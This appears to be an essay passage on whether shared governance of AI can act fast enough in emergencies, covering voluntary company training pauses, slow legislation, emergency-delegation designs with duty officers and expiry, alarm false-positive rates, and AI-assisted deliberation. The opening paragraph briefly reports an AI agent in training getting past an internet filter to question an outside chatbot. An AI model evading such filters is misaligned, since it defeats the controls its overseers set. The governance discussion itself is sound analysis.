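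AI companies have shown how quickly a central decision can follow a warning. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September, the Press Trust of India reported, it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Earlier, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

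Laws have taken far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That amendment went from proposal to law in about eight months, so legislators can move faster, at least to postpone existing rules.

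The companies' pauses were voluntary, so they could end them at will. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it would make that judgment itself. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Although a law takes longer to pass than a company policy, it would make such commitments slower to abandon. Central control also doesn't guarantee a quick response, since OpenAI let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue after a warning in June.

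In an interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei said that legislation is too slow to shape Claude's constitution today, and that this is also a reason to be careful about regulating AI. His objection is strong for details that change every few months. But a parliament could set the constitution's main aims and let an agency answerable to it settle the wording. Most changes to a constitution are also not emergencies, and in the toy example, consulting more people is better when a few months' delay does little harm.

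### Emergency delegation

Supporters of shared governance can reply that people should take time before an emergency to decide who may act quickly during one. This arrangement, called emergency delegation, lets a small body act fast, within limits and subject to later review.

Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, accepts that dictatorship is the most efficient system if one counts only the time and effort of making decisions. But a dictator can impose harmful decisions on everyone else, so the power needs limits. The two economists also distinguish between authorising one named person and letting anybody act for the group. A town that lets one commissioner order road repairs will waste less money than one that lets every resident order them at public expense. Similarly, naming a few emergency officers is safer than letting every member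 of an AI network take emergency action.

The network in the water example, for instance, could appoint three duty officers and let any two of them suspend all access to the model for 48 hours. Access would then return unless a majority of members voted to extend the suspension. The officers could not alter the model, publish it or expel anyone, and independent reviewers would report on what they did. This arrangement has four safeguards, each of which can fail: a trigger set in advance, narrow powers, automatic expiry and later review.

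Suppose a monitoring system checks the network every hour, detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one ordinary hour out of 1,000. If there is one real attack a year, the officers will receive about nine false alarms for every genuine one, and they may start to ignore the alarms. Making the system less sensitive would cause it to miss more attacks. No list of emergency triggers can cover every unforeseen shock, so the officers also need some discretion, which lets them partly decide what counts as an emergency.

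Compound's pausing group had powers too narrow for the emergency it faced. Overly broad powers are also dangerous, because someone who can rewrite the software during an emergency can also rewrite the limits on their own powers. Caputo describes how the United States Supreme Court decided that deferring to agencies' own interpretations of the law gave them too much autonomy. An emergency body should likewise not have the final word on the extent of its powers. But its own interpretation will probably prevail in the first few hours, because no court can rule that fast.

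After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended nearly two years later, when a new law made several of the emergency powers part of ordinary law.

The pandemic created similar risks. By May 2020, more than 100 countries had introduced laws that harmed democratic processes, according to Linköping University (2020), which cites an estimate that up to 82 faced a medium or considerable risk of continued damage. The early research that Sorsa and Kivikoski reviewed is more encouraging. It found that most restrictions on democracy were temporary and that established democracies were resilient. But one study in their review found that weak, poorly prepared democracies were considerably more likely to declare an emergency than dictatorships or strong, better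 prepared democracies. Expiry dates on emergency powers probably work best where courts and parliaments are strong enough to enforce them, and a new AI network might have neither institution.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60%. This rising threshold fits the toy example, because the need for speed usually falls with time and more people can then take part. It does not help if the officers have already done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a model.

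Britain's parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020 and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. The first of these debates lasted about 90 minutes, and the vote did not cover most lockdown rules, which ministers had imposed under a 1984 law. People who review emergency decisions can also make officers too cautious if they criticise only false alarms, so they should examine decisions not to act as well.

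Emergencies could also be handled without a central body. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* considers leaving them to states and localities the safest option for democracy. For AI, this would mean giving each water plant or data centre its own switch, which would protect that site but could not stop a runaway AI elsewhere.

Delegating emergency decisions to a small body is a good answer to the objection that shared governance is too slow, as long as the emergency calls for a short, reversible stop. This answer is much less convincing when the response is irreversible or requires force, because a mistake by the small body may then do as much harm as the emergency.

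### What AI can speed up

AI could also reduce the time that discussions spend on reading and writing. In the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, Karacapilidis and colleagues develop an assistant that checks facts, summarises comments, finds contradictions and helps people build arguments. Sharoff looks at how AI could turn official language into plain words and help citizens express their experience as clear arguments. Somebody would still have to check the output of these tools for mistakes.

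Reading and writing are only part of making a shared decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered the country's abortion law over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and the referendum followed in May 2018. Even if AI had reduced those ten days of meetings to one, the process would still have taken about a year and a half. Much of the remaining time went on a parliamentary committee, legislation and a public campaign, during which people had to make up their minds.

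Suppose a network needs 30 days for a decision: 12 to gather and summarise evidence, 6 to draft proposals, and 12 for members to think and bargain. If AI did the gathering and drafting ten times as fast, the decision would still take about 14 days. Bargaining may be the hardest part to shorten, because members who hold out for a better deal usually understand the proposal already. AI delegates could bargain and vote in seconds, but only if members trusted the delegates to represent their views.

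Faster discussion would still allow wider participation. If AI cut the cost of consulting each person from 25 to 6.25 in the toy example, the best number of people would rise from two to four and the total cost would fall from 100 to 50. But attackers can also use AI to work faster, which makes every hour of delay more harmful and could cancel the gain.

AI may be more useful before an emergency than during one. It could simulate thousands of attacks, estimate how often a trigger would raise a false alarm, and look for cases where the officers would lack the power they needed. Members would then have weeks to discuss the results. Compound's token holders, for instance, might have learned from a simulated runaway payment that their pausing group could not stop one.
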